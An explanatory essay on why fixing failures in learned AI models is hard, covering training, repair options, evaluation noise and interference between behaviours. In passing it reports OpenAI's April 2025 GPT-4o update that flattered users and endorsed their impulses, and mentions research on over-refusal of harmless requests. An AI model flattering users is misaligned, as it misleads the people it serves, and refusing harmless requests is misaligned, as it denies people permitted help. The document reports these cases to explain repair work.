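# Why fixing AI failures is hard: interference between behaviours and the cost of new training data

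## What it means to repair a learned model

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers that training adjusts, rather than on rules that somebody wrote by hand. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are learned models, and so are the vision systems of driverless cars. A repair is any change meant to remove a failure in a model: a new instruction, a filter, an edit to the numbers, more training, or a return to an older version. Some repairs take an evening, while others take months or replace one failure with another, and people who work on these systems disagree about why.

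A user writes that he wants to wash his car and that the car wash is 50 metres away, then asks, "Should I walk or drive?" He should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The question circulated online, and Felix Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put it to a long list of systems, many of which got it wrong. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* includes a wrong answer from OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 Mini, which recommended walking because getting into the car, starting it, manoeuvring and parking would usually take longer than a 50-metre walk. The claim about time is true, but walking would leave the car at home.

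This is a logic failure, meaning a wrong answer to a question that can be solved in a step or two from what the user has provided or the model has already learned. The same model would presumably answer yes if asked whether a car must be present to be washed, so the fact was available but the model did not use it.

### How a language model gets its behaviour

The numbers inside a learned model are called its weights. A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights by multiplication and addition through many layers, and produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* is a complete toy version in 200 lines of code, with 4,192 weights. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had 1.6 billion, and modern models have hundreds of billions.

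The weights start out random, so at first the model produces nonsense. Training improves it by guessing, checking and updating, in the summary that CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* gives. The checking needs a measure of error, which is the loss. For a single guess the usual formula is

loss = −log p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, uses the example "to be or not to …". If the model gives "be" a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. A model that was certain of the right token would have a loss of zero.

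The updating needs to know which way to move each weight. For every weight, a procedure called backpropagation works out what happens to the loss if that number goes up a little. Karpathy illustrates this with two numbers, a = 2 and b = 3, and a loss of a × b + a, which comes to 8. Raise a by 0.001 and the loss rises by about 0.004, so the slope for a is 4; the slope for b is 2. Training then moves each number against its slope:

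new weight = old weight − step size × slope.

With a step size of 0.01, a becomes 1.96 and b becomes 2.98, and the loss falls from 8 to about 7.8. Real training repeats a more elaborate version of this step an enormous number of times. Karpathy's toy model learns from a list of 32,000 first names to produce plausible names. Over a thousand steps, its loss drops from about 3.3, which is what random guessing among 27 tokens would give, to about 2.4.

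What the model has learned about car washes is stored in its weights, not in a definition that somebody wrote. Many of the same weights also help produce its answers about cooking and tax law, so changing them to correct one answer can affect the others.

Developers train a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a vast collection of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue any text but is not yet a good assistant. CSET notes that it will struggle to refuse harmful requests and will not have learned to think problems through.

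The next step is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically questions paired with good answers. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining and only the text differs, so a developer can use fine-tuning to teach a tone of voice, a medical specialty or the right answer about the car wash.

Reinforcement learning, which usually follows, doesn't give the model an example answer to copy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely and those like the poorly rated ones less likely. Some rewards are mechanical, as when a program checks a sum, while others stand in for human taste. OpenAI says it tries to reward correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether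 users like the answer, among other things, and the weight it gives to each affects how the model responds. A reward for brisk, practical advice might well favour "walk, it's only 50 metres" if nobody checks whether the car gets there too.

The stages differ greatly in cost. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a full training timetable, which is rarely published, for a mid-sized model with 32 billion weights. Pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 chips. Everything after that took about nine days, including roughly two for fine-tuning and five for reinforcement learning. The whole run would cost about $2.75 million at market rates, using a recipe the team had already worked out on smaller models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading commercial system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of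 dollars.

Users interact with a system that includes more than the model's weights. The model usually receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions written by the developer, before the user's first message. Other software may screen the inputs and outputs. These additions can greatly change how the system behaves. CSET recounts that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 refused to criticise the country's ruling party when people used it online, but not when they downloaded the weights and ran them alone. Anthropic has sold a single set of weights as two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with stricter safeguards around Fable. Anyone trying to repair a model therefore first has to find out whether the fault is in the model or in what surrounds it.

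### Six repairs, from quick to slow

Developers can intervene at any of these levels. In rough order of speed, the options are:

1. Return to the old version. The developer sends users' messages to the previous set of weights again, and gives up whatever the update had improved.
2. Change the system prompt. New instructions alter the text that the model reads before it answers, and the weights stay as they were.
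3. Add an output filter. A separate program inspects each answer and blocks or rewrites the bad ones, so the model still makes the mistake and the user does not see it.
4. Edit the weights. In model editing, engineers calculate a direct change to selected weights that should alter one fact or behaviour.
5. Fine-tune. Further training on examples of the right behaviour, or reinforcement learning with a corrected reward, shifts a great many weights by small amounts.
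6. Retrain. The developer goes back to an early stage and trains again on changed data, which replaces everything the model learned after that stage.

The order is only rough. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The release finished on a Friday, and OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt on Sunday night. It began restoring the old version on Monday, which took around 24 hours because moving that much traffic at once is risky. The new prompt was therefore in place more than a day before the rollback finished. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) published a comparison of the prompt before and after the change; the earlier version included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preference. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised changes to its training methods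 and further guardrails. Developers commonly use a quick repair to limit a problem while they work on a slower one.

The quick options look weak for the car wash mistake. Returning to the old version helps only if that version answered correctly. A developer could add a system prompt instruction to check whether an errand requires bringing something along, but the model would then process that instruction with every request, including requests for poems and spreadsheet formulas. A filter would have to recognise the mistake, and a program that could do so reliably would already have solved the problem that the model could not. The remaining option is to change the weights, which requires the developer to decide exactly what the model should learn.

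### From complaint to release

Somebody has to notice the failure first. Developers can learn of it from user complaints or from their own monitoring. People quickly report a failure that makes them laugh, like the car wash, but slightly wrong advice in a plausible tone may go unreported for a long time.

Developers next have to reproduce the failure, which may take more than running the same input again. Chatbots usually choose among several likely tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce "drive" on one attempt and "walk" on the next. The wording and the earlier conversation also affect the answer. Developers therefore ask many times and in many ways, and measure how often the model fails. They must also decide how broadly to define the failure. It could cover only this one sentence, car washes at any distance, or every errand in which the thing to be serviced has to come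 too, such as a bicycle with a flat tyre or a dog due at the vet. A repair that completely fixes the model's answer to the one sentence may do nothing for the other errands.

Diagnosis means finding out why the model fails. CSET lists the training data, the training goal, the model's architecture, the system around it and the conversation itself as possible sources, and warns that they interact and that a fix may not work. Several explanations are plausible for the car wash failure. The training text may contain plenty of advice to walk short distances but almost nothing about bringing one's car to a car wash, because people already know to do that. A reward may have favoured short answers, or healthy ones. Or the model may be poor at using unstated facts on any topic. Fatema Tuz Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, interviewed four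 researchers who maintain models of this general kind, and concluded that the available tools often show that something is wrong but don't help much in finding the cause. Four interviews is a small sample, and developers do sometimes find a cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a chatbot's tendency to mention goblins to a single reward.

The next step is to collect examples. One person Zohra and Johnson interviewed had a model that did badly on names that sounded as if they came from a particular ethnic group, and the remedy was to find datasets with many such names and retrain. There is no ready-made dataset for the car wash case, so people or other models must write one. It needs errands where driving is right and similar errands where walking is right, such as going to the car wash to ask about its prices, because a model trained only on the first kind may learn to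 recommend driving everywhere.

Training on the examples may be the most straightforward part, but it takes more than one attempt, because a step size that is too small leaves the failure in place and one that is too large can disrupt much of the model's other behaviour. Ettinger and colleagues ran their fine-tuning at four step sizes in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 more hours checking and combining the results.

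The developer checks that the failure has gone, using questions that were not among the training examples, and that everything else still works. Something that worked before an update and fails after it is a regression. When training aimed at one behaviour causes a regression in another, the effect is called interference. OpenAI's testing before a release includes automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat, safety tests, long sessions in which experienced staff talk to the model, and a trial with a small number of users. A test suite can only find regressions that somebody thought to look for, and OpenAI's had no test for flattery in April 2025.

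Finally, the developer releases the model, which exposes it to far more situations than any test did. The developer then watches for new complaints, some of which will start the sequence again.

### Four views of where the difficulty lies

Everyone who has been through this sequence agrees that it can go badly. They differ on which part of it is to blame.

One view is that repair is hard because many behaviours share the same weights. A change that corrects the car wash answer also affects answers that were fine, so the hard part is limiting the damage. Another view is that training works once the right examples exist, but people still have to find, write and check them. A more pessimistic view, held mainly about logic failures, is that models learn patterns in text instead of the rule behind them. A repair then corrects the car wash answer but not the ones about the bicycle and the dog.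 Optimists think such failures belong to weak models, and that most will disappear in better models without anyone working on them specifically.

These views can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations. If shared weights are the main obstacle, retraining should regularly damage other behaviour, and repairs should be hard to confine to their targets. Someone who blames missing data would expect modest damage as long as the new examples are broad enough and some old ones stay in the mix. The pessimists and the optimists directly disagree about whether logic failures survive from one generation of models to the next. The views also all differ on what takes time in a repair, which could be collecting examples, looking for side effects, repeatedly patching one more case, or waiting for the next model.

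## How debugging a learned model differs from patching a program

In late August 2025, some people who asked Claude a question in English received an answer with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle. Others received code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces both problems to a change that engineers made on 25 August to some of the servers that run the model. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have come next. The engineers withdrew the change on 2 September and added a check for out-of-place characters to their release process. A check like this is a regression test, which runs before later releases and fails if the old bug has come back.

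This bug occurred inside an AI service, but it was in ordinary code. Engineers write the programs that load a model's weights, send each request to a suitable machine and choose tokens from the probabilities, and they can patch those programs like any others. Another bug from the same weeks sent some short requests to servers configured for very long ones. It first affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4, but after a routine change to how the system distributed traffic, that rose to 16% in the worst hour. The engineers corrected the routing without changing the weights.

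Repairing the car wash answer also starts with a complaint. The steps that follow have the same names (reproduce the failure, find the cause, change something, test), but the work at each is rather different.

### Finding the cause

Two faults that Anthropic found in the same month in Claude Code, its programming assistant, show the contrast. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change of 26 March 2026 that should have deleted Claude's older reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it at every turn, and Claude began to repeat itself and make odd choices. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers took over a week to find it. When they later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty change and the surrounding code, the model found the bug by reading.

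The engineers could not have found the other fault by reading the prompt. On 16 April they added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between Claude's actions to 25 words, and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After complaints, they removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of tests, and one test showed that the new line lowered performance by 3%. The line is plain English and contains no mistake, but its effect on the quality of Claude's code depends on the weights, so the engineers had to measure it.

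Although the car wash answer resembles the prompt fault, no line anywhere tells the model to recommend walking. A developer can print every weight, but, as *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026) explains, a wrong answer results from how a great many weights combine. The training text is no easier to search. FineWeb, a public collection of web pages for training language models, has about 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person more than 80,000 years to read at 250 words a minute. OpenAI found a single source for the goblins, but developers can't count on that for other faults.

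*Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* comes from a research group whose software can locate some faults. DeepLocalize, from 2021, records the values that pass between a model's layers during training, compares them with values from healthy training, and reports which layer or setting is responsible for a problem. DeepDiagnosis, from 2022, checks for eight kinds of error and suggests a repair for each. These tools help when training itself has gone wrong, for example because the step size is badly set or a layer has stopped passing on any signal, but a model can pass all these checks and still give the wrong answer about the car wash.

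S. Zayd Enam's *Why is machine learning 'hard'?* makes an older argument based on the number of places where a fault can occur. Enam writes that a fault in ordinary code usually lies in either the method or the programmer's implementation of it. A learned model can also fail because of its data, or because the model itself is too simple to represent the right answer. If each of these four sources can go wrong in n ways, the number of combinations rises from n² to n⁴. With ten ways each, that means 10,000 combinations instead of 100.

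The job is easier than the count suggests, because nobody checks the combinations one by one, and Enam notes that training also provides extra clues, such as a plot of the loss over time. But these clues can mislead. Enam once had a loss that kept jumping back up at intervals, which looked like a data problem but came from a coding mistake that had left the training examples badly shuffled. Software Engineering Daily's *Machine Learning is Hard with Zayd Enam* (2017) adds that a model with a bug may still give usable results, and that partial failures are harder to fix than complete ones. A chatbot that handles tax questions but fails at the car wash is a clear example of a partial failure.

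### Deciding what counts as correct

The engineers who fixed the deletion bug knew exactly what the code should have done: delete the old reasoning once, after an hour. A program's specification is a statement of what it should do. If the specification is precise enough, a computer can check a mathematical proof that the code meets it. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether language models can fix real software faults in this way.

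A specification for the car wash answer is harder to write. The rule "recommend driving when the errand needs the car" works for the original question, but the developer must also specify which errands need the car, and the answer changes if the user only wants to buy a voucher or left the car there yesterday. Nobody could write such rules for everything people ask a chatbot, which is a large part of why developers train models on examples. It also means they have no full definition of correct behaviour when they need to repair a model.

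People who build image models have the same trouble with a much simpler task. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) asked 18 practitioners to decide whether an imagined model, built by an intern, was ready to use. The model tells kitchens from bedrooms and other rooms, to help blind people understand the spaces they live in. One practitioner wanted accuracy above 95%, because the users were blind. Another would have asked the business what was good enough, and a third would have compared the model's performance with how often people agree. One pointed out that what counts as a kitchen or a dining room depends on the culture. None had a precise way to judge how serious each kind of failure was, or when fewer failures of one kind would make up for more of another.

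The people interviewed looked for causes mostly by trial and error, as programmers do, but they often acted on an explanation without testing it first, and sometimes had no explanation in mind. The experts typically began by trying other model designs and training settings, and looked at the images last. That may be sensible when trying something new takes less effort than finding an explanation, though the developer may end up with a better score without knowing why. Three quarters of the more experienced participants talked about looking for hidden failures only when the interviewer prompted them. There was good reason to look for such failures, because the intern's training pictures came from the web, while the model would have to work on photographs taken by blind people at home.

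The four researchers in Zohra and Johnson's interviews used similarly simple methods, such as printing intermediate values and running small tests. One had written scripts that put the details of every failure in a table. They often traced failures to badly formatted input, which a developer can see. One complained that every tutorial covers how to build a model but not what might go wrong.

### Software fixes break things too

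Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against building superhuman AI, describe modern AI systems as "grown, not crafted". Developers design the training process but not the behaviour it produces. A model is still software, and a computer produces every answer by executing code. But the code that multiplies and adds the weights would run the same way with weights that gave the right answer, so a programmer won't find the mistake there.

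Ordinary programs are also hard to fix reliably, which people who think that models and programs differ in kind tend to overlook. Fixed bugs can return, and software doesn't necessarily become more reliable with age. *The Mythical Man-Month*, by Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, describes both problems. Brooks reports an observation by Betty Campbell of MIT that fixed bugs tend to reappear in new releases. He also cites a study of a large operating system in which each release affected more of the program's parts than the one before, and programmers came to spend more and more of their effort on flaws that earlier fixes had introduced. He put the chance that fixing one defect introduces another at 20 to 50 percent.

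Brooks gave no data for that estimate. Decades later, *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, by Yin, Yuan and colleagues, examined fixes to Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs discovered after release were incorrect and had affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the order in which parts of a program happen to run, the share was 39%. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, describes chains in which the fix for one regression accidentally causes the next.

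In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that their software occasionally dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the root cause, a mismatch between two levels of numerical precision, and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which operations had run beforehand and whether debugging tools were on.

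Ordinary software can also be inconsistent, and a significant share of fixes to it break other things. It differs from a learned model mostly in what engineers can do afterwards. Anthropic's team reduced the token bug to a short program that reproduced it, showed that program to the people who had developed the fast method, and switched to an exact method. Yin and colleagues found that 27% of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never worked on the files involved, and a company can address this by giving the job to someone who knows the code. Nobody knows a model's weights the way a developer knows code, because nobody wrote them.

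Programmers can also get some idea of how far a change will reach by looking up which other parts of a program use a piece of code before changing it. Brooks blamed bad fixes partly on programmers who repair what is visible and overlook effects elsewhere, and thought that a clean structure and very good documentation would help. Some engineers say of learned systems that changing anything changes everything. There is no equivalent way to look up what a change will affect, since each training step can move any of the weights.

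The difference in how long one trial takes seems less likely to last. Enam estimated that it takes tens of hours or days to learn whether a change to a model has worked, while a web programmer sees the result at once. But Brooks's programmers aimed for only four test runs a day, with a two-and-a-half-hour wait for each, and couldn't keep that up. He found that ten runs within a six-hour block were far more productive than ten runs spaced three hours apart, because people kept their concentration. Faster machines have since removed most of the wait for programmers, and could shorten it for people who train models.

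### Why a passed test shows less

A regression test for the deletion bug is simple to interpret. The developer starts a session, leaves it for an hour, sends two messages, and checks whether the later reasoning is still there. If the program passes, it will almost certainly pass again tomorrow. A chatbot answering "drive" once is much weaker evidence of a repair. If the repaired model still says "walk" one time in twenty, it has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of answering correctly ten times in a row, so ten correct answers would be weak evidence that the repair had worked. The developer would need 59 in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in twenty, and that result would apply only to the exact wording tested.

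Developers can reduce the role of chance by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the system picks among likely tokens, to zero. The system should then always pick the most probable token, but in practice results still vary. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two test conditions at temperature zero that were identical until a model had failed its first attempt at a coding task. First attempts should therefore have matched, yet on 113 of 980 tasks the first attempt passed in one condition and failed in the other. In long tasks, a small early difference can change the result because each new token depends on the ones before it.

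The total score can hide these changes. *ComponentBench* (2026) reports two runs of GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, on 278 tasks that involve operating a computer. The score was 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome, about 24 in each direction. A negative flip is a test item that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. Developers look for negative flips after an update to see what it broke. Comparing these two runs in the same way would show about 24 negative flips, even though the model had not changed.

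Some tests are more consistent. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which covers particle physics software, ran its tasks five times on ten models, and 82.5% of the combinations of model and task gave the same result every time. That is consistent enough to compare groups of models, but a developer who wants to know whether one particular behaviour survived an update still has to repeat the test.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, works out how large a difference has to be before it means anything. Scores vary because a model gives different answers to the same question, and also because the test contains only some of the questions that it might have contained. For a model that gets a share p of N questions right, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in its score, is

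standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / N).

HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, has 164 questions, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Comparing two models involves chance variation in both scores, which multiplies the error by √2, and the usual standard of statistical significance multiplies it by another 1.96. Two scores near 50% therefore have to differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant. If an update raised the score from 50% to 58%, the gain could easily be due to chance, and an update that lowered it to 42% might have done no damage.

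Wang finds that the smallest detectable difference falls to about 8 points if the developer compares both models question by question on the same questions, and to between 2 and 4 if the developer also averages many answers to each question. The averaging is expensive when each answer is a long piece of work. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at a set of 500 real software problems and found that the score from a single run could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. They calculate that detecting an improvement of 2 points takes about 9 runs and an improvement of 1 point about 36, figures that *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites. Chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Detecting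 a small loss takes just as many, which makes it hard to check that a repair has done no harm elsewhere.

Repeating a question in the same words misses the variation that comes from how people type. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. Typing errors, odd spacing and similar changes to words had the most consistent effect. The most harmful of these lowered the average score of Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning, by 9.3. Full paraphrases lowered Claude's score by only 0.4 points, but GPT-5's by 5.7. Another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have tidied the questions, so the paraphrase figures could understate the effect of people's own rewordings. The researchers ran each version of a question only once, however, so some of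 the changed answers come from ordinary variation between runs rather than from the altered text.

This variation can also hide ordinary bugs. Anthropic's routine tests missed the serving faults of August 2025, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users complained, but at first their complaints looked much like the usual ones. In its postmortem, the company wrote that it had relied too heavily on "noisy evaluations". It has since developed tests that more reliably distinguish working versions of its software from broken ones.

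## The view that shared weights make repairs collide

People who hold this view expect a repair to change answers that nobody meant to change, because the weights behind a bad answer also help to produce good ones. Their oldest evidence is a 1989 experiment in which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught addition to a small neural network, an early relative of today's language models. They trained it on 17 sums that involve a one, such as 4 + 1 and 1 + 7, until it got them all right, and then on 17 sums that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the sums with a one fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten rounds, and to zero by the fifteenth.

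McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference. Researchers already knew that new learning disturbs old learning in such networks, but they tended to describe the effect as mild or easy to avoid. People forget more slowly. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers who had learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", for instance) forgot the pairs gradually as they learned new adjectives for the same syllables. McCloskey and Cohen blamed the network's single set of shared weights, as did Roger Ratcliff, who found the same effect in other networks. Those shared weights also let a network handle inputs it has never seen, which makes the problem awkward to remove.

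Some of the forgetting was less complete than it looked. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn what it had apparently lost. Relearning was often very quick, though later work found cases where it wasn't.

Engineers at Google came to a similar view from running commercial systems. In a 2014 workshop paper, *Machine Learning: The High-Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*, Sculley, Davydov and colleagues warned that learned models are quick to build but can be very expensive to maintain. A year later, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues stated the principle that "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If a model uses a hundred input signals and one of them starts to behave differently, retraining may change the weights on all the other 99. Adding or removing a signal can have the same effect, as can adjusting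 the step size or the choice of training data.

If an input signal has always been too high, the model has learned to allow for that, so an engineer who quietly fixes the signal makes the model worse. Sculley and colleagues also describe teams that leave a faulty model alone and train a small second model to correct its output. Once several of these corrections are stacked, improving any one of them can make the whole system less accurate, leaving the team unable to make further improvements.

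This is testimony from experienced engineers, who give no measurements of how often it happens. The slogan also leaves out the size of the effect, which matters because a tiny change to every answer is harmless, but a large change to a few answers may not be.

### What one training step does to another behaviour

A short calculation gives the size, at least for a small step. Call the behaviour under repair A and some other behaviour B. Each has a loss, and each loss has a slope for every weight in the model. The full list of slopes for one loss is its gradient, written here as g_A or g_B. A training step on A moves every weight against its slope, so the change in the weights is −η × g_A, where η is the step size. To find what this does to B, multiply each weight's movement by B's slope for that weight and add up the results:

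change in B's loss ≈ −η × (g_A · g_B).

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and sums the results. B's loss falls when the dot product is positive, so B improves along with A, and B gets worse when it is negative.

In Karpathy's two-number example, the slopes were 4 and 2. With those slopes as g_A and a step size of 0.01, the effect on B depends on B's own slopes. If they are 1 and 1, the dot product is 4 + 2 = 6, and B's loss falls by about 0.06. If they are 1 and −3, the dot product is 4 − 6 = −2, and B's loss rises by about 0.02. If they are 1 and −2, the dot product is zero, and B's loss stays about the same even though B depends on both of the weights that moved. Two behaviours that share weights therefore collide only when they need those weights to move in opposing directions overall.

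The dot product is the same whichever behaviour comes first, and *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves a matching symmetry for a single training step in language models. So if a training step on the car wash question worsens the answer about walking to the bakery, a step on the bakery question also worsens the car wash answer.

The rule is an approximation whose error grows with the square of the step size. Training also takes thousands of steps, and the gradients change along the way. French describes "weight cliffs", places where even a slight change to the weights would destroy what the network had learned. The rule can't be used to detect a cliff just beyond the next step.

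*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) develops the rule into a tool for language models. It tracks the probability of each possible answer to one question while the model trains on another, and splits the change into three factors. The first is the gap between what the model currently predicts for the training question and what the developer wants. The second, called the kernel, uses dot products of gradients to measure how similar the two questions are to the model. The third depends on how the model currently spreads its probability over answers to the tracked question. The side effect is large when the gap is wide and the similarity is strong. Ren's longer treatment of the framework, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), compares the analysis to working out how forces move objects.

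For example, training a network to read handwritten digits on a picture of a 4 raises the probability it gives to "4" for that picture and for other 4s. It also wrongly raises that probability for 9s that look like 4s, but hardly changes it for digits that look nothing like a 4. Over many steps, the network comes to mix up 4 with 9 and 5 with 3 more than other pairs.

Ren and Sutherland then fine-tuned language models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 questions and answers, and tracked how the probabilities of various other answers changed. Paraphrases of a correct answer became slightly more probable at first, then less probable as the models increasingly favoured the exact wording in the training data. Strings of random words became less probable from the start. More worryingly, a good answer to one training question kept becoming more probable even when the model was asked something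 unrelated. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning can strengthen some made-up answers this way, since a model may respond to one question with material that belongs to another.

They also looked at repairs that train against a bad answer. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, gives the model a better and a worse answer to the same question and pushes their probabilities apart. If the worse answer was already very unlikely, pushing it down further also lowers the probability of nearly everything else. The lost probability goes mostly to whatever was already most likely, which may also be wrong. Training on both answers first reduced the problem by making the worse one less unlikely. The resulting models won 65% to 69% of comparisons with models trained the usual way when ChatGPT was the judge, and 52% to 60% when Claude was.

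The framework assumes that one example's influence on another, relative to the rest, stays fairly steady during training. The researchers checked this on digits and on their language models, which are small by current standards. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), by other researchers, applies the framework to over-refusal, where a model trained to turn down harmful requests also turns down harmless ones that resemble them.

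### A repair with three weights

A model small enough to work out by hand shows how a repair spills over and how to stop it. It has three weights, w = (w₁, w₂, w₃), and its output is w · x, where 1 means "drive" and 0 means "walk". The three numbers in each input x record whether the errand needs the car, whether the distance is short, and whether the user only wants to buy something small. The car wash question is x₁ = (1, 1, 0), and a trip to a bakery 50 metres away is x₂ = (0, 1, 1).

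All the weights start at zero, so the model recommends walking in both cases, which is right for the bakery and wrong for the car wash. The smallest change that raises the car wash output to 1 gives w = (½, ½, 0), with w₃ left at zero because it has no effect on that output. Ordinary training on the car wash question alone reaches the same weights, because every step moves them in proportion to x₁. But the bakery question also uses w₂, the weight for short distances, so its output rises to ½, halfway between walking and driving.

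The developer could then train on the bakery question until its output is back at 0. The smallest change that does this gives w = (½, ¼, −¼), which lowers the car wash output to ¾. Training on the car wash again raises the bakery output to ⅛, and each further repair partly undoes the one before.

If the developer trains on both questions together, with a target of 1 for the car wash and 0 for the bakery, the smallest change that meets both targets is w = (⅔, ⅓, −⅓).

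| Training | Weights | Car wash (should be 1) | Bakery (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Car wash only | (½, ½, 0) | 1 | ½ |
| Car wash, then bakery | (½, ¼, −¼) | ¾ | 0 |
| Both together | (⅔, ⅓, −⅓) | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the weight for short distances still favours driving, but the weight for small purchases cancels it out when the user is going to the bakery. The developer only had to include the bakery question, which the model already answered correctly before the repair. There was no need to separate the two behaviours or find out which weights they shared.

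Including examples of old behaviours in new training is known as replay, or rehearsal. The gradient rule shows why it works. If each step follows both gradients added together, the change in B's loss is about

−η × (g_A · g_B + g_B · g_B).

The added term multiplies B's gradient by itself, so it is never negative and can only lower B's loss. While B's answers are perfect, its gradient is zero and the term has no effect. Once training on A starts to make B worse, the gradient grows and the term counteracts the damage. McCloskey and Cohen's network had no such protection because its training no longer included the old sums.

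Replay can't help if the model can't distinguish two situations. Suppose the user left the car at the car wash yesterday and asks how to get there. The right answer is now "walk", but the three input numbers are still (1, 1, 0), and no weights can map the same input to both 1 and 0. The model needs a fourth input that records where the car is. So a repair can avoid interference when the model can represent the difference between the situations and the developer has data for the behaviours that must stay the same.

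Animals also seem to benefit from learning things together. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. Relearning the 40-second wait took them as long as learning the 8-second one, as if they had forgotten the first lesson. Rats that had learned both waits at the same time could later switch between them quickly.

Another reason not to treat the addition experiment as a forecast for language models is that McCloskey and Cohen's network had been trained only on its 17 sums. McRae and Hetherington found that if a network first trains on a random sample from a highly regular domain, it can later learn new items without catastrophic interference, because they look much like the old ones. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, from 1993, describes this technique as prior training on a large body of items of the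 same type. Pretraining a language model does this on an enormous scale, so a collapse from 100% to zero within fifteen rounds would be surprising today. Smaller losses remain possible and show up as negative flips.

### More features than dimensions

The number of features a language model can keep separate depends partly on its width. The width, or number of dimensions, is the length of the list of numbers the model uses to represent the text at each layer. Researchers think of a feature, such as "this is about cars" or "this is a date", as a direction in the space those numbers describe. If two features are at right angles, their dot product is zero, and the model can change one without changing the other. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions that are all at right angles to each other.

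Models need many more features than that. A typical language model has more than fifty thousand tokens in its vocabulary and at most a few thousand dimensions, even before counting more abstract ideas. When a model represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions overlap, which is called superposition. In a plane, for example, two directions can be at right angles, but three can be at most 120 degrees apart from each other. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is −½ for each pair here, so strengthening one feature weakens the other two.

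Overlap shrinks as the space gets wider. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a known geometric limit. If ν directions of length 1 share m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least

√((ν − m) / (m × (ν − 1))).

With three directions in two dimensions, this gives the ½ above. When there are far more directions than dimensions, it is about 1/√m, where m is the width, or 0.032 for a width of 1,000 and 0.016 for a width of 4,000. The squared overlap is then about 1/m, so it halves when the width doubles.

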